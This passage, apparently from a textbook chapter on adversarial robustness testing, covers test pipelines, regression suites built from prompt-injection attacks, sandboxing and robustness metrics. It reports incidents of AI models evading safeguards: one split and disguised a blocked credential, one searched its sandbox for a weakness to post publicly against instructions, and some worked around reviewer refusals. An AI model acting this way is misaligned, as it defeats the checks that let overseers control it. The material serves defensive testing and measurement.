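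A nightly failure is harder to interpret because the attacker model searches afresh each night and may have found a weakness that has been there for months. The person who gets the alert should first run the new attack several times on last week's version. If it never works there, a recent change is probably at fault and the team can revert it. If it works there, yesterday's changes didn't cause the problem, and holding up today's merges wouldn't fix it. The alert still needs a deadline for a response, because people learn to ignore alerts that nobody has to answer.

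At release, the age of the weakness no longer matters, because this is the last chance to keep it from users. The gate blocks the release unless someone with the authority to accept the risk does so by name. Once the system is live, a failed test can no longer block the release, so the team has to decide in advance what the person on call may do. For System B, that person might restore the previous version or make the assistant ask for confirmation before every message it sends.

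### What should start a run

The first tier starts as soon as System A's developers finish retraining the system. A change to the code that crops and resizes camera images can start the first tier immediately, because the weights already exist. New training photographs should start the checks at data intake, before anyone spends money on training.

System B changes in more ways. Someone may edit the system prompt, add a tool or let the assistant search another source. Replaying old attacks is a reasonable test of an edited prompt, but it isn't enough for a new tool. If the assistant can now edit calendars, none of the 200 stored attacks will try to cancel a meeting, because they all predate that ability. The team has to write new scenarios before the replay is a useful test of the tool. If the assistant starts searching a shared drive, the team needs to find out who can write to that drive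 and so plant attacks there.

The supplier of System B's model may also change it without notice, and no ordinary CI trigger will fire because nothing in the team's repository has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures at launch. A team that tested a model at launch may therefore be using a somewhat different one now. If the supplier offers dated versions, the team can request a specific one and treat each move to a newer version as a proposed change. If not, the team can send the model a fixed set of a few hundred prompts every day and watch for a jump in how often it refuses, calls a tool or follows a planted instruction. These rates are more useful than a comparison of the text because exact wording varies even when the model hasn't changed.

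Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give wider support for this list of triggers in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, noting that robustness evidence can go out of date when the production data, the model or the conditions of use change. They drew up 43 requirements for a robustness audit from 74 published studies, then surveyed 128 practitioners, whose comments led to one more requirement, about external components and suppliers. The survey measured whether practitioners thought the requirements relevant and workable, and nobody has yet shown that audits built on them catch more problems. Still, it is telling that practitioners noticed the gap about suppliers, since published experiments usually hold the model fixed.

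A team can avoid missing a trigger by keeping a manifest, a single file that lists everything the system's behaviour depends on. System B's manifest would include the supplier's model version, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the searchable sources and the safeguard settings, with a cryptographic hash for each item the team controls. Any change to the manifest starts the first tier. The judge and the attacker model belong in a separate manifest because changing either affects the results but not the assistant.

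### What a run costs

The cost of an attack on System A is easy to estimate. PGD needs one forward pass and one backward pass for every step, so the cost is

images × steps × restarts = 1,000 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 forward and backward passes.

Square needs no gradients and therefore no backward passes, but it makes many more queries:

images × queries = 1,000 × 5,000 = up to 5,000,000 forward passes.

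The team times its own model to convert these counts into minutes. Suppose one graphics processor (GPU) can do 2,000 forward passes a second, and a backward pass takes twice as long. A forward and backward pass together take 1.5 milliseconds, so PGD takes 150 seconds. Square takes up to 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. PGD therefore fits within the first tier's ten-minute limit, while Square has to run at night.

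With a model ten times slower, PGD would take 25 minutes and Square about seven hours. The team could then run PGD on 200 images for each proposed change, which takes five minutes, and on the full thousand overnight. Cutting images is better than cutting steps, because fewer images make the estimate noisier, while fewer steps weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

Each step of the sticker attack averages over many simulated views, which multiplies the number of passes. With 20 patterns, 1,000 steps and 30 views a step, the attack takes 600,000 forward and backward passes, or 15 minutes on the faster model. Running Square on the release tier's 10,000 images takes up to seven hours. The backdoor test takes as much compute as a training run, so it is only worth doing before a release or when somebody changes the data filters.

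The team can save time by dropping images that the model has already got wrong, since further attacks on them can't change robust accuracy. System A misclassifies 40 of the 1,000 photographs before any attack. If the first PGD run makes it misclassify 300 of the other 960, the remaining four runs only need to cover 660. This reduces the PGD total from 100,000 forward and backward passes to at most 72,000. If System A still classifies 640 photographs correctly after all five PGD runs, Square needs at most 3.2 million queries instead of 5 million.

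This shortcut has two drawbacks. Square runs only on the images for which PGD failed, so its success rate doesn't measure its strength as a standalone attack. The run also gets slower as the model gets more robust, because more images survive to the later attacks. The time limit should allow for the worst case, or the pipeline may cut off a run because the model has improved.

System B's test budget is measured in time and money rather than passes. Suppose each attempt takes 30 seconds and costs 2 cents, and the supplier allows 50 attempts at once. Replaying 200 stored attacks three times each takes six minutes and costs $12. The attacker model is slower because each message depends on the previous reply, so the attempts within a scenario must run one after another. With all 50 scenarios running side by side, 25 messages take about 13 minutes. The release test, with its 500 rehearsals, takes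 more than four hours and costs $525. Paying for more capacity wouldn't shorten it. Splitting the rehearsals among several independent attackers would, but each attacker would have less experience to learn from.

Owotogbe and colleagues list computation, running time and infrastructure among the constraints on robustness testing, and point out that these constraints in turn limit the strength of the evidence. A first-tier result should therefore never replace a release-tier result just because it is more recent.

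### Turning a successful attack into a regression test

Suppose a System B user reports that the assistant sent her travel dates to a stranger. The hostile e-mail that triggered this is 900 words long, mostly an ordinary newsletter. The team has several things to do before it can turn the e-mail into a regression test.

First, somebody has to *reproduce* the attack. They send the e-mail 20 times to a test account running the same version of the assistant, and it works 7 times. They should record that rate because it determines how many times the suite must try this attack. If the weakness returned at the same success rate, the chance of detecting it would be 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, with three attempts and about 99% with ten. Three attempts are therefore too few for an attack like this one, and the team might allow ten.

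Reproduction can fail even when the original report is accurate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work unattended for very long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But it notes in a footnote that a replay won't always lead to the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. If a replay shows no misbehaviour, the safeguards might have worked, or the model might have behaved differently. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations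 it replayed, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

Next, the tester reduces the attack to the part that matters. The tester removes a paragraph, tries the e-mail again several times, and keeps the shorter version if it still works about as often. This may shrink the 900 words to 60. The tester also replaces the user's name and travel dates with invented ones, because a test suite should not contain anyone's private mail. The longer version is also worth keeping, with the private details replaced, because the newsletter text may be what got the attack past the filter.

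Some attacks can't be reduced to a very short test. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner detected an authentication token (a credential used by programs) and blocked the long-running model. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a test containing only one of them would miss the problem. The team has to store the whole sequence for such attacks, with enough of the environment to run it again.

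The team then *labels* the attack with its NIST identifier, the channel it came through, the attacker's goal, who found it and when, and which versions it worked on. The team also records exactly what counts as success, because a later judge may otherwise use a different criterion. Here, the attack succeeds if an e-mail containing the planted travel dates reaches an outside address.

The team next *deduplicates* the stored attacks, because an attacker model that has found one good trick will produce hundreds of versions of it. If 300 of System B's 400 stored attacks hid text in white letters, a filter for white letters could cut the suite's attack success rate by three-quarters without fixing any other weakness. The team groups attacks by technique, since deleting only exact copies would leave these variants in the suite. It keeps two or three attacks from each group in the first tier, moves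 the rest to the nightly run, and reports results by group.

Finally, the team *stores* the attack under version control, along with the contents of the test mailbox and the versions of the assistant and judge. It should check that the test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one, since a test that has never failed may be broken. It should also limit access to the collection because it contains working attacks on the team's own product.

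For System A, a photograph of a real sign with tape across it can go straight into the suite. An image from PGD is less useful, because the attack calculated its pixel changes for one particular set of weights. After retraining, the old image may no longer fool the model, even though a new PGD run would succeed just as easily. The team should therefore store the original photograph and the attack's settings, and rerun the attack on each version. The old altered image is still worth replaying, but only to test whether attacks carry over from one version to the next.

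### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, on a much larger scale, for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, OpenAI wrote that it was using regression tests to ensure that all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods remained covered, and that it was starting a new round of attacks. The system card then gave the results for the cyber and biological safeguards. OpenAI tested the model together with its safeguards by replaying known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of established ones, and running automated searches for new methods.

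The replay showed "no material regressions" on the old jailbreaks tested, and the variations produced no successful exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. But the searches for new methods turned up more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The card doesn't specify how many old jailbreaks the replay included or what would have counted as material, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the replay was.

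One measured part of the automated search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in Nvidia A100 equivalents, the same as running 1,000 A100s for more than eight days. That figure covers only the model under attack, not the attacker models. Many of the attackers could also see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders cannot. Few teams have these resources, but the division of labour works at any scale.

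OpenAI also placed a gate before wide internal use, earlier than the release gate in the table. Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them widely as coding agents. This evaluation tests whether a model keeps to the limits set for it even when nobody is attacking. A period of restricted use followed. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new safeguards until it did.

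This makes sense for smaller teams too. If System B's developers try each new version on their own mail before release, they are exposing real mailboxes to it, so they should run at least the stored attacks first.

### Making two runs comparable

PGD starts each run with a small random change to the original photograph, within the permitted limit, so two tests of the same weights can give slightly different results. Fixing the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, removes most of this variation. But the test then tries the same starting points every time, and a model could do well on those by luck. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed seed when testing proposed changes, so that the team can compare two versions, and a new seed each night. The pipeline records each new seed so that anyone can repeat a surprising result. Seeds help less with a rented LLM,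 because many suppliers don't promise identical answers even with identical settings. The only real remedy there is to repeat the attempts.

The judge and the attacker model need fixed versions as well. If a new judge counts fewer responses as leaks, System B's attack success rate falls even though the assistant has not changed. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones.

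The Astra card contains an example, a test of how often a model tries to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer. In the main part of the card, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. An appendix added later in September, which uses slightly updated versions of the tests, reports 7.3% for the same model and setting. Chance may explain some of the difference, but if a CI pipeline had updated the test and the model on the same day, the rise would have looked like a worse model. OpenAI dealt with this by rerunning Astra on the updated tests alongside the newer models. A CI team can similarly run both the old and new tests on one unchanged version of its system before retiring the old test.

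Stored transcripts make it much easier to change judges. If the team keeps every message, tool call and reply, it can give last month's transcripts to the new judge and read the cases where the two judges disagree. The transcripts should also record the settings, because settings can be wrong too. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after publication because of a misconfiguration.

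A team that rents its model may not get a full record from the supplier. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. System B's developers can at least log everything that passes through their own software, including each tool call and its result.

### Keeping the tests away from live systems

A good test of System B is a real attempt to make it send private mail to a stranger. The safest arrangement uses a mailbox of invented messages, a mail server that stores outgoing messages instead of delivering them, and passwords that don't work on any real system. The network should block every address except the few the test needs.

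In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let models reach the systems of real organisations. Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the use of its frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the other workloads one at a time.

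An adversarial test deliberately pushes a model towards bad behaviour, so it needs a stronger boundary than one that only stops accidents. A capable model may get past such a boundary even when nobody has asked it to attack. OpenAI's long-running model was once working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's rules asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, found one, and made the public submission.

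The pipeline can also test the sandbox boundary. Before each run, a short script inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address and read a file it shouldn't be able to access. If either attempt succeeds, the pipeline cancels the run before any model starts. OpenAI reports that it continuously runs automated tests of this kind on its own workload and network boundaries.

Removing the network altogether is stricter still. OpenAI tested Astra on a version of ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, that stays offline throughout and doesn't let the model install software packages. The UK AI Security Institute went further and used other LLMs to simulate every tool, so the model being tested couldn't access any real system.

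Simulation loses some realism. OpenAI checked one of its simulators by showing a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. A model under test that notices the simulation may behave differently, so a pass in a simulator needs extra scrutiny.

The weekly tests can't be fully isolated because they check the live service. The team can limit the danger by using its own accounts, sending mail only to addresses it controls, and warning whoever monitors for intrusions. It should also get the supplier's permission. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts whose activity passes its risk thresholds for cyber or biological misuse, and a jailbreak test in those areas looks much like real misuse from the outside.

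Test material can also leak into training data and live systems. If System A's altered photographs entered the next training set, the model would learn those images and the nightly results would overstate its robustness. System B's hostile e-mails should likewise stay out of any collection that the live assistant searches. Printed stickers should go on a sign in a private yard, out of view of passing cars.

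### Tools and their upkeep

Open-source tools for running these tests do different jobs. Six common ones are listed here with the tier each suits best.

| Tool | Tests | Main job | Best tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | Classifiers and other predictive models | A wide library of attacks, including evasion, poisoning, extraction and membership inference | Nightly, release |
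| Foolbox | Mainly image classifiers | Evasion attacks that share one interface | Proposed change, nightly |
| garak | LLMs | Scans a model with ready-made attacks and scores the replies | Nightly, deployed |
| PyRIT | LLMs and the systems around them | Building blocks for attacks over several turns, including attacker models | Nightly, release |
| promptfoo | Prompts and LLM applications | Runs test cases from a configuration file and can fail a build | Proposed change |
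| Inspect | LLMs and agents | A framework for writing evaluations, with tools, sandboxes and detailed logs | Release |

For System A, the team might use ART for poisoning and privacy attacks, and AutoAttack's own code for the pixel test. For System B, promptfoo could replay the stored attacks and PyRIT could run the attacker model. A team that already has a good test runner may need only the attacks from these tools.

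Anyone who adopts one of these tools also takes on a dependency that may stop working. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, published in August 2026, measured how well such tools are maintained. The researchers began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and searched GitHub with 43 terms for others written in Python. They checked 334 candidates by hand and kept 17, for a total of 28. They counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

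Only five of the 28 tools were active. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. ART, which IBM gave to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, was active and had 109 contributors by the time of the study. Foolbox, with 55 attacks, had not changed since 2024. Popular tools were not always active, and CleverHans was inactive despite having over 6,400 stars, the most of any tool in the study.

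The researchers also estimated how long a tool stays active after its first code appears. Their summary gives a median of 3.39 years, but one passage in the results gives 2.89, so the figures support only "about three years". The sample is small and doesn't include garak, PyRIT, promptfoo or Inspect, which may stay active for longer or shorter periods. An inactive tool can still be useful because, as the researchers note, some small tools are simply finished.

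AutoAttack's code had last changed in 2023, but the machine-learning libraries it depends on still change, and an upgrade could break the attack without producing an error message. The attack would then find fewer adversarial examples, and System A would appear to have improved. After every upgrade, the team should therefore run the attack on an old, weak model whose robust accuracy it already knows, because a sudden rise in that figure would mean the test is at fault.

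Even in an active project such as ART, maintainers took an average of 173 days to close an issue, so a team that finds a bug should expect to fix it locally or work around it. Besides each tool's exact version, the study recommends recording its dependencies, the date of the run and whether the project was still active. Keeping a copy of the whole test environment is also wise, because the team may need to repeat an old result after the project is no longer available.

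## Measuring robustness beside accuracy

A night's run produces thousands of results, which the team has to reduce to a few numbers it can compare between versions. Depending on the counting rules, a single run on System A can give a failure rate of 43%, 44%, 47% or 50%, all correctly calculated.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model gets it right under every change that the rules allow:

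robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x) / (number of images)

Here x is the original image, x′ an altered copy, f(x′) the model's prediction and y the correct label. The calculation averages over images but uses only the worst altered copy of each, because an attacker needs only one change that works.

The unaltered image x is within ε of itself, so any image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

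Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values, and a limit of 8 steps either way allows up to 17 settings for each. Testers instead run several attacks and count the image as a failure if any attack succeeds.

Suppose a new version of System A gets 940 of 1,000 photographs right. The team attacks it with PGD and AutoAttack, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps (ε = 8/255). The figures for Systems A and B are again invented.

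| Test | Photographs still right | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 940 | 94.0% |
| PGD alone | 560 | 56.0% |
| AutoAttack alone | 510 | 51.0% |
| All attacks together | 500 | 50.0% |

Robust accuracy is 50.0%. PGD fooled the model on 10 photographs that the stronger AutoAttack missed. Averaging the two results would give 53.5%, which is the expected accuracy against an attacker who tries only one of the two attacks, chosen at random.

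The pipeline has to store the result for each photograph to count how many survive both attacks. From the totals alone, that number could be anything from 130 to 510.

### The same run with other denominators

The attacks spoiled 440 answers that had been right, and the attack success rate depends on what the team divides by.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 440 / 940 | 46.8% | Share of correctly classified photographs that at least one attack spoiled |
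| 440 / 1,000 | 44.0% | The same photographs as a share of the whole test set |
| 500 / 1,000 | 50.0% | Share wrong by the end, including the 60 that were wrong at the start |
| 810 / 1,880 | 43.1% | Share of separate attacks that worked: 380 by PGD and 430 by AutoAttack, each tried on 940 photographs |

The first calculation is the most sensible for attack success rate (ASR), because an attack can't cause an error the model was already making. If a team switches between the four calculations from month to month, its reported ASR will change even if the model hasn't.

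Even the sensible ASR can make a bad model look good. A rival version that got 700 photographs right without an attack and 490 under attack would have an ASR of 210/700, or 30.0%, which looks much better than System A's 46.8%. But it would get fewer photographs right than System A under attack, and 240 fewer without an attack.

In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "stop" to every photograph has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, because no attack can change its answer. If 50 of the 1,000 photographs show stop signs, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 5.0%, and anyone who sees either figure will know something is wrong.

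Robust accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives every sign equal weight. The vandal in System A's threat model targets stop signs. If System A gets only 9 of the 50 stop signs right under attack, its robust accuracy on them is 18%, which the overall figure of 50.0% does not show. The team should report robust accuracy on stop signs separately.

### The curve of accuracy against epsilon

The 50.0% figure applies to one perturbation size. Repeating the test at other sizes gives a curve, and two versions with similar results at one size may have quite different curves.

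| Largest change per pixel, in brightness steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of System A | 94% | 86% | 74% | 50% | 27% | 11% |
| Alternative version | 91% | 88% | 83% | 54% | 9% | 1% |

The alternative is ahead by 4 points at 8 steps but behind by 18 at 12 steps. This could happen if its developers had trained it to resist changes only up to 8 steps. A team that tested only at 8 would choose the alternative, which would be a poor choice if a real attacker could make changes of 12 steps without being noticed. The limit of 8 is partly a guess about what people will notice, so it's unwise to base the decision on it alone.

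The curve can only stay level or fall, because every change allowed at 4 steps is also allowed at 8. If a measured curve rises, the attack at the larger size has missed a change that the attack at the smaller size found.

This rule also saves time, because a photograph that fails at 4 steps counts as a failure at 8, 12 and 16 without another run. Alternatively, the team can use FAB to find the smallest successful change for each photograph. Accuracy at any ε is then the share of photographs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. If the smallest changes for four photographs are 3, 7, 9 and 20 steps, accuracy is 75% at 4 steps, 50% at 8 and 25% at 12.

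### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can give the altered photograph to System A and see the wrong answer. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with this budget, did not work. A better attack could lower the measured 50.0% but not raise it, so the figure is an *upper bound* on System A's true robust accuracy.

The true success rate of attacks can be far above the lower bound that a test gives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests in which Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers, and no extra safeguards, Shade did not achieve any of its goals in 200 attempts at each. The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a stronger version of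 Shade, which Gray Swan supplied later, achieved 78.6% of its goals against the same Opus 4.5 in the same mode, again within 200 attempts. Anthropic adds that the scenarios were simplified and that success rates in real use would probably be lower.

Unlike attacks, *certification* proves mathematically that no change within a given distance can alter the model's answer. *Certified accuracy* at ε is the share of images that the model gets right and for which the proof covers every change up to distance ε. It is a *lower bound* on robust accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe. If a model's certified accuracy is 38% and its accuracy under attack is 50%, its true robust accuracy lies between the two, provided both figures use the same model and the same measure of distance.

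*Randomised smoothing* is one way to get such a proof. The system makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Suppose the classifier answers "stop" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The proof must then establish how much an attacker can change the photograph before "stop" might lose its majority.

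The proof assumes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that the classifier labels "stop" from the rest, and the attacker moves the photograph straight towards that boundary. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement would reduce the share of "stop" copies faster. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

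1. A share p of the noisy copies falls on the "stop" side, so the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original photograph.
2. If the attacker moves the photograph a distance r towards the boundary, the share on the "stop" side falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
3. This share stays above one half as long as Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ is above zero.

"Stop" therefore keeps its majority for every change smaller than

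R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.25, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If the attacker moves the photograph by 0.20, the model still classifies at least 68% of the noisy copies as "stop". At 0.32 the guaranteed share falls to one half, so a majority for "stop" is no longer guaranteed. The tester estimates p from a sample of noisy copies and uses the low end of the estimate, so that luck in the sample doesn't inflate the radius.

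A certified radius of 0.32 covers only small changes to a picture. The radius is a straight-line (ℓ2) distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels. In a picture with 3,072 brightness values, changing every value by 1.5 steps uses up the radius. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a distance of 1.74, far outside it. A sticker that covers a tenth of the picture and shifts each value there by half the brightness range gives about 8.8. The certificate is correct, but it offers no protection against such a sticker and little help with the test at 8 steps.

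The proof covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original System A, so the team would have to deploy the smoothed one and classify every camera image many times. Noise with a σ of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, makes signs harder to read and usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but also tends to lower p. Other methods certify the per-pixel limit directly by calculating the range of values each layer of the network could produce, but they become difficult with large networks.

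### Attempts, scenarios and k

Smoothing doesn't help with System B, because epsilon has little meaning for an e-mail. The team has to rely on attacks, and the choice of unit matters even more than it did for photographs.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. They also made every model break its rules on every behaviour they were trying to provoke. A supplier could therefore truthfully report the attack success rate as either roughly 3.4% per attempt or 100% per behaviour.

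Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card reports attack success per attempt and per scenario for a web browsing test with 389 scenarios and 10 attack texts for each. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios, which is an ASR at 10.

Anthropic's denominator for attempts includes only the injections that the model viewed, because a model may take a route through a website that never reaches the hostile text. Counting unseen injections would make a model that navigates badly look more secure. For System B, the team should confirm in the log that the assistant opened the hostile message before counting an attempt as resisted.

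Attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is a suitable measure when an attacker sends the same e-mail once to each of a million people, because it predicts how many of them will fall victim. If the attacker keeps targeting one person, ASR at k is more suitable. System B's threat model allows 25 live messages per scenario, so its main figure should be ASR at 25.

### Why repeated attempts add up more slowly than expected

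It is tempting to calculate ASR at k from the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The published figures for Opus 4.5 are a good test of this formula. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed a chart from Anthropic's announcement that gives success rates for five models after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rates.

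| Model, with thinking | 1 attempt | 10, reported | 10, formula | 100, reported | 100, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.4% | 99.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58.0% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

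The formula overestimates ASR at k every time, by 36 points for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, because it assumes that every scenario is equally difficult. Suppose instead that attacks never work in one scenario and work 10% of the time in another. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, from which the formula predicts an ASR of 99.4% after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because attacks will almost certainly succeed at least once in the second scenario and never in the first. Further successes in the second scenario raise the rate per attempt but don't change ASR at k.

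The correct calculation gives each scenario i its own probability pᵢ and averages the results:

ASR at k = average over scenarios of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

A simple mixture model comes close to the Opus 4.5 series. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%, the expected success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%.

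The three published points don't establish that 37% of the scenarios are safe, because another mixture fits them about as well. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts in 41% of scenarios and 7.9% of the time in the other 59%, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 33.5% and 62.9%. The two mixtures disagree only about larger budgets. After 1,000 attempts, the first predicts 63% and the second 85%. Nobody can tell from the published points which is nearer the truth, so a team concerned about 1,000 attempts has to test with that many.

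Unequal difficulty may not be the only cause. Similar attacks tend to fail together, which also slows the rise. An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, because it learns from each failure and improves its later attempts.

Estimating ASR for a smaller attack budget than the one tested is safer than estimating it for a larger one. Suppose the team replays 25 stored attacks in a scenario and one succeeds. A random 10 of those 25 would include the successful attack 40% of the time, so the scenario counts as 40% when the team averages ASR at 10 across scenarios. This method works for stored attacks because their order doesn't matter, but not for an attacker model, whose tenth message depends on the previous nine.

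### Which test the Opus 4.5 figures come from

Press accounts disagree about the source of the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% figures for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat attributes them to Shade's attacks in coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" prompt injections.

A success rate of 63.0% after 100 attempts can't come from the coding test in the system card. In that test, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.3% or 0.7% after one attempt, depending on the thinking mode, and 10.0% or 17.5% after 200. The rate after 100 attempts can't be higher than the rate after 200, because further attempts never undo a success. The card does report results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan built from attacks in the 2025 contest.

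The card has two ART charts, one covering only indirect prompt injection and the other adding direct injection and jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The 63.0% probably belongs to the combined chart, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on indirect injections alone. The 16.5% uses corrected grading, so the comparison isn't exact, but the correction seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

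System B's developers are mainly worried about a stranger who plants text in an e-mail, so 16.5% is the more relevant figure and 63.0% would overstate the danger nearly fourfold. Gray Swan selected attacks that had already succeeded against several models, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary scammer's first e-mail works. Newer models also do better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on a different benchmark.

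### Measuring whether the system is still useful

An assistant that refuses every request or has crashed has an ASR of zero. The team therefore needs to report three other measures beside every robustness figure for System B: task success without an attack, task success under attack, and wrongful refusals.

Task success without an attack is the equivalent of clean accuracy. The team gives the assistant ordinary jobs, such as finding a flight number or answering a dentist's message, in a mailbox with no hostile text. A script or judge then checks whether the assistant finished them.

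For task success under attack, the assistant gets the same jobs with hostile text in the mailbox. Each run has one of four outcomes. Take the earlier example of 500 attempts on System B, 40 of which succeeded:

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User's task done | 390 | 25 |
| User's task not done | 70 | 15 |

The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 40/500, or 8%. Task success under attack should count only the 390 runs in which the assistant completed the task and the attack failed, which gives 78%. Including the 25 runs in which both the assistant and the attacker succeeded would give 83%, but in such a run the assistant could reply to the user's dentist and also send the user's password to a stranger.

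The attack success rate counts the 70 runs in the lower left corner as failed attacks because the attacker didn't reach the goal. But the hostile text still stopped the assistant from doing its work in those runs, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption.

*Wrongful refusals* are legitimate requests that the system declines. They also lower task success, but counting them separately lets the team distinguish an overcautious assistant from an incapable one, and the two need different fixes. The test set should include legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as a user asking to send her passport scan to a travel agent. Everyday mail contains so few of these that almost any filter would do well on a random sample of it.

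Suppose the team compares four versions of System B:

| Version | ASR at 10 | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 92% | 78% | 3% |
| Stricter filter | 12% | 90% | 84% | 5% |
| Very strict filter | 4% | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A gate based only on ASR would select the last version. The stricter filter has the highest task success under attack of the four, because removing the hostile text often lets the assistant continue its task. The very strict filter is harder to judge. Over 10,000 ordinary tasks, it would leave about 1,900 more undone than the stricter filter. Against ten attackers who each make ten attempts, it would prevent on average less than one further hijacking. That trade-off might be acceptable if a single hijacking could empty a bank account, but the team needs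 both columns to discuss it.

Robustness and accuracy should be reported together because models that score alike on one can differ on the other. In published tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic used 49 malicious requests and 61 that were harmless or had legitimate uses, and ran each 10 times. With the tool's standard protective instructions in place, Opus 4.5 refused 97.35% of the malicious requests and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 96.73%, but Opus 4.5 succeeded on 96.52% of the legitimate requests and Haiku 4.5 on only 86.07%. The instructions improved both results for Opus 4.5, which without them had refused 77.80% of the malicious requests and succeeded on 93.07% of the legitimate ones.

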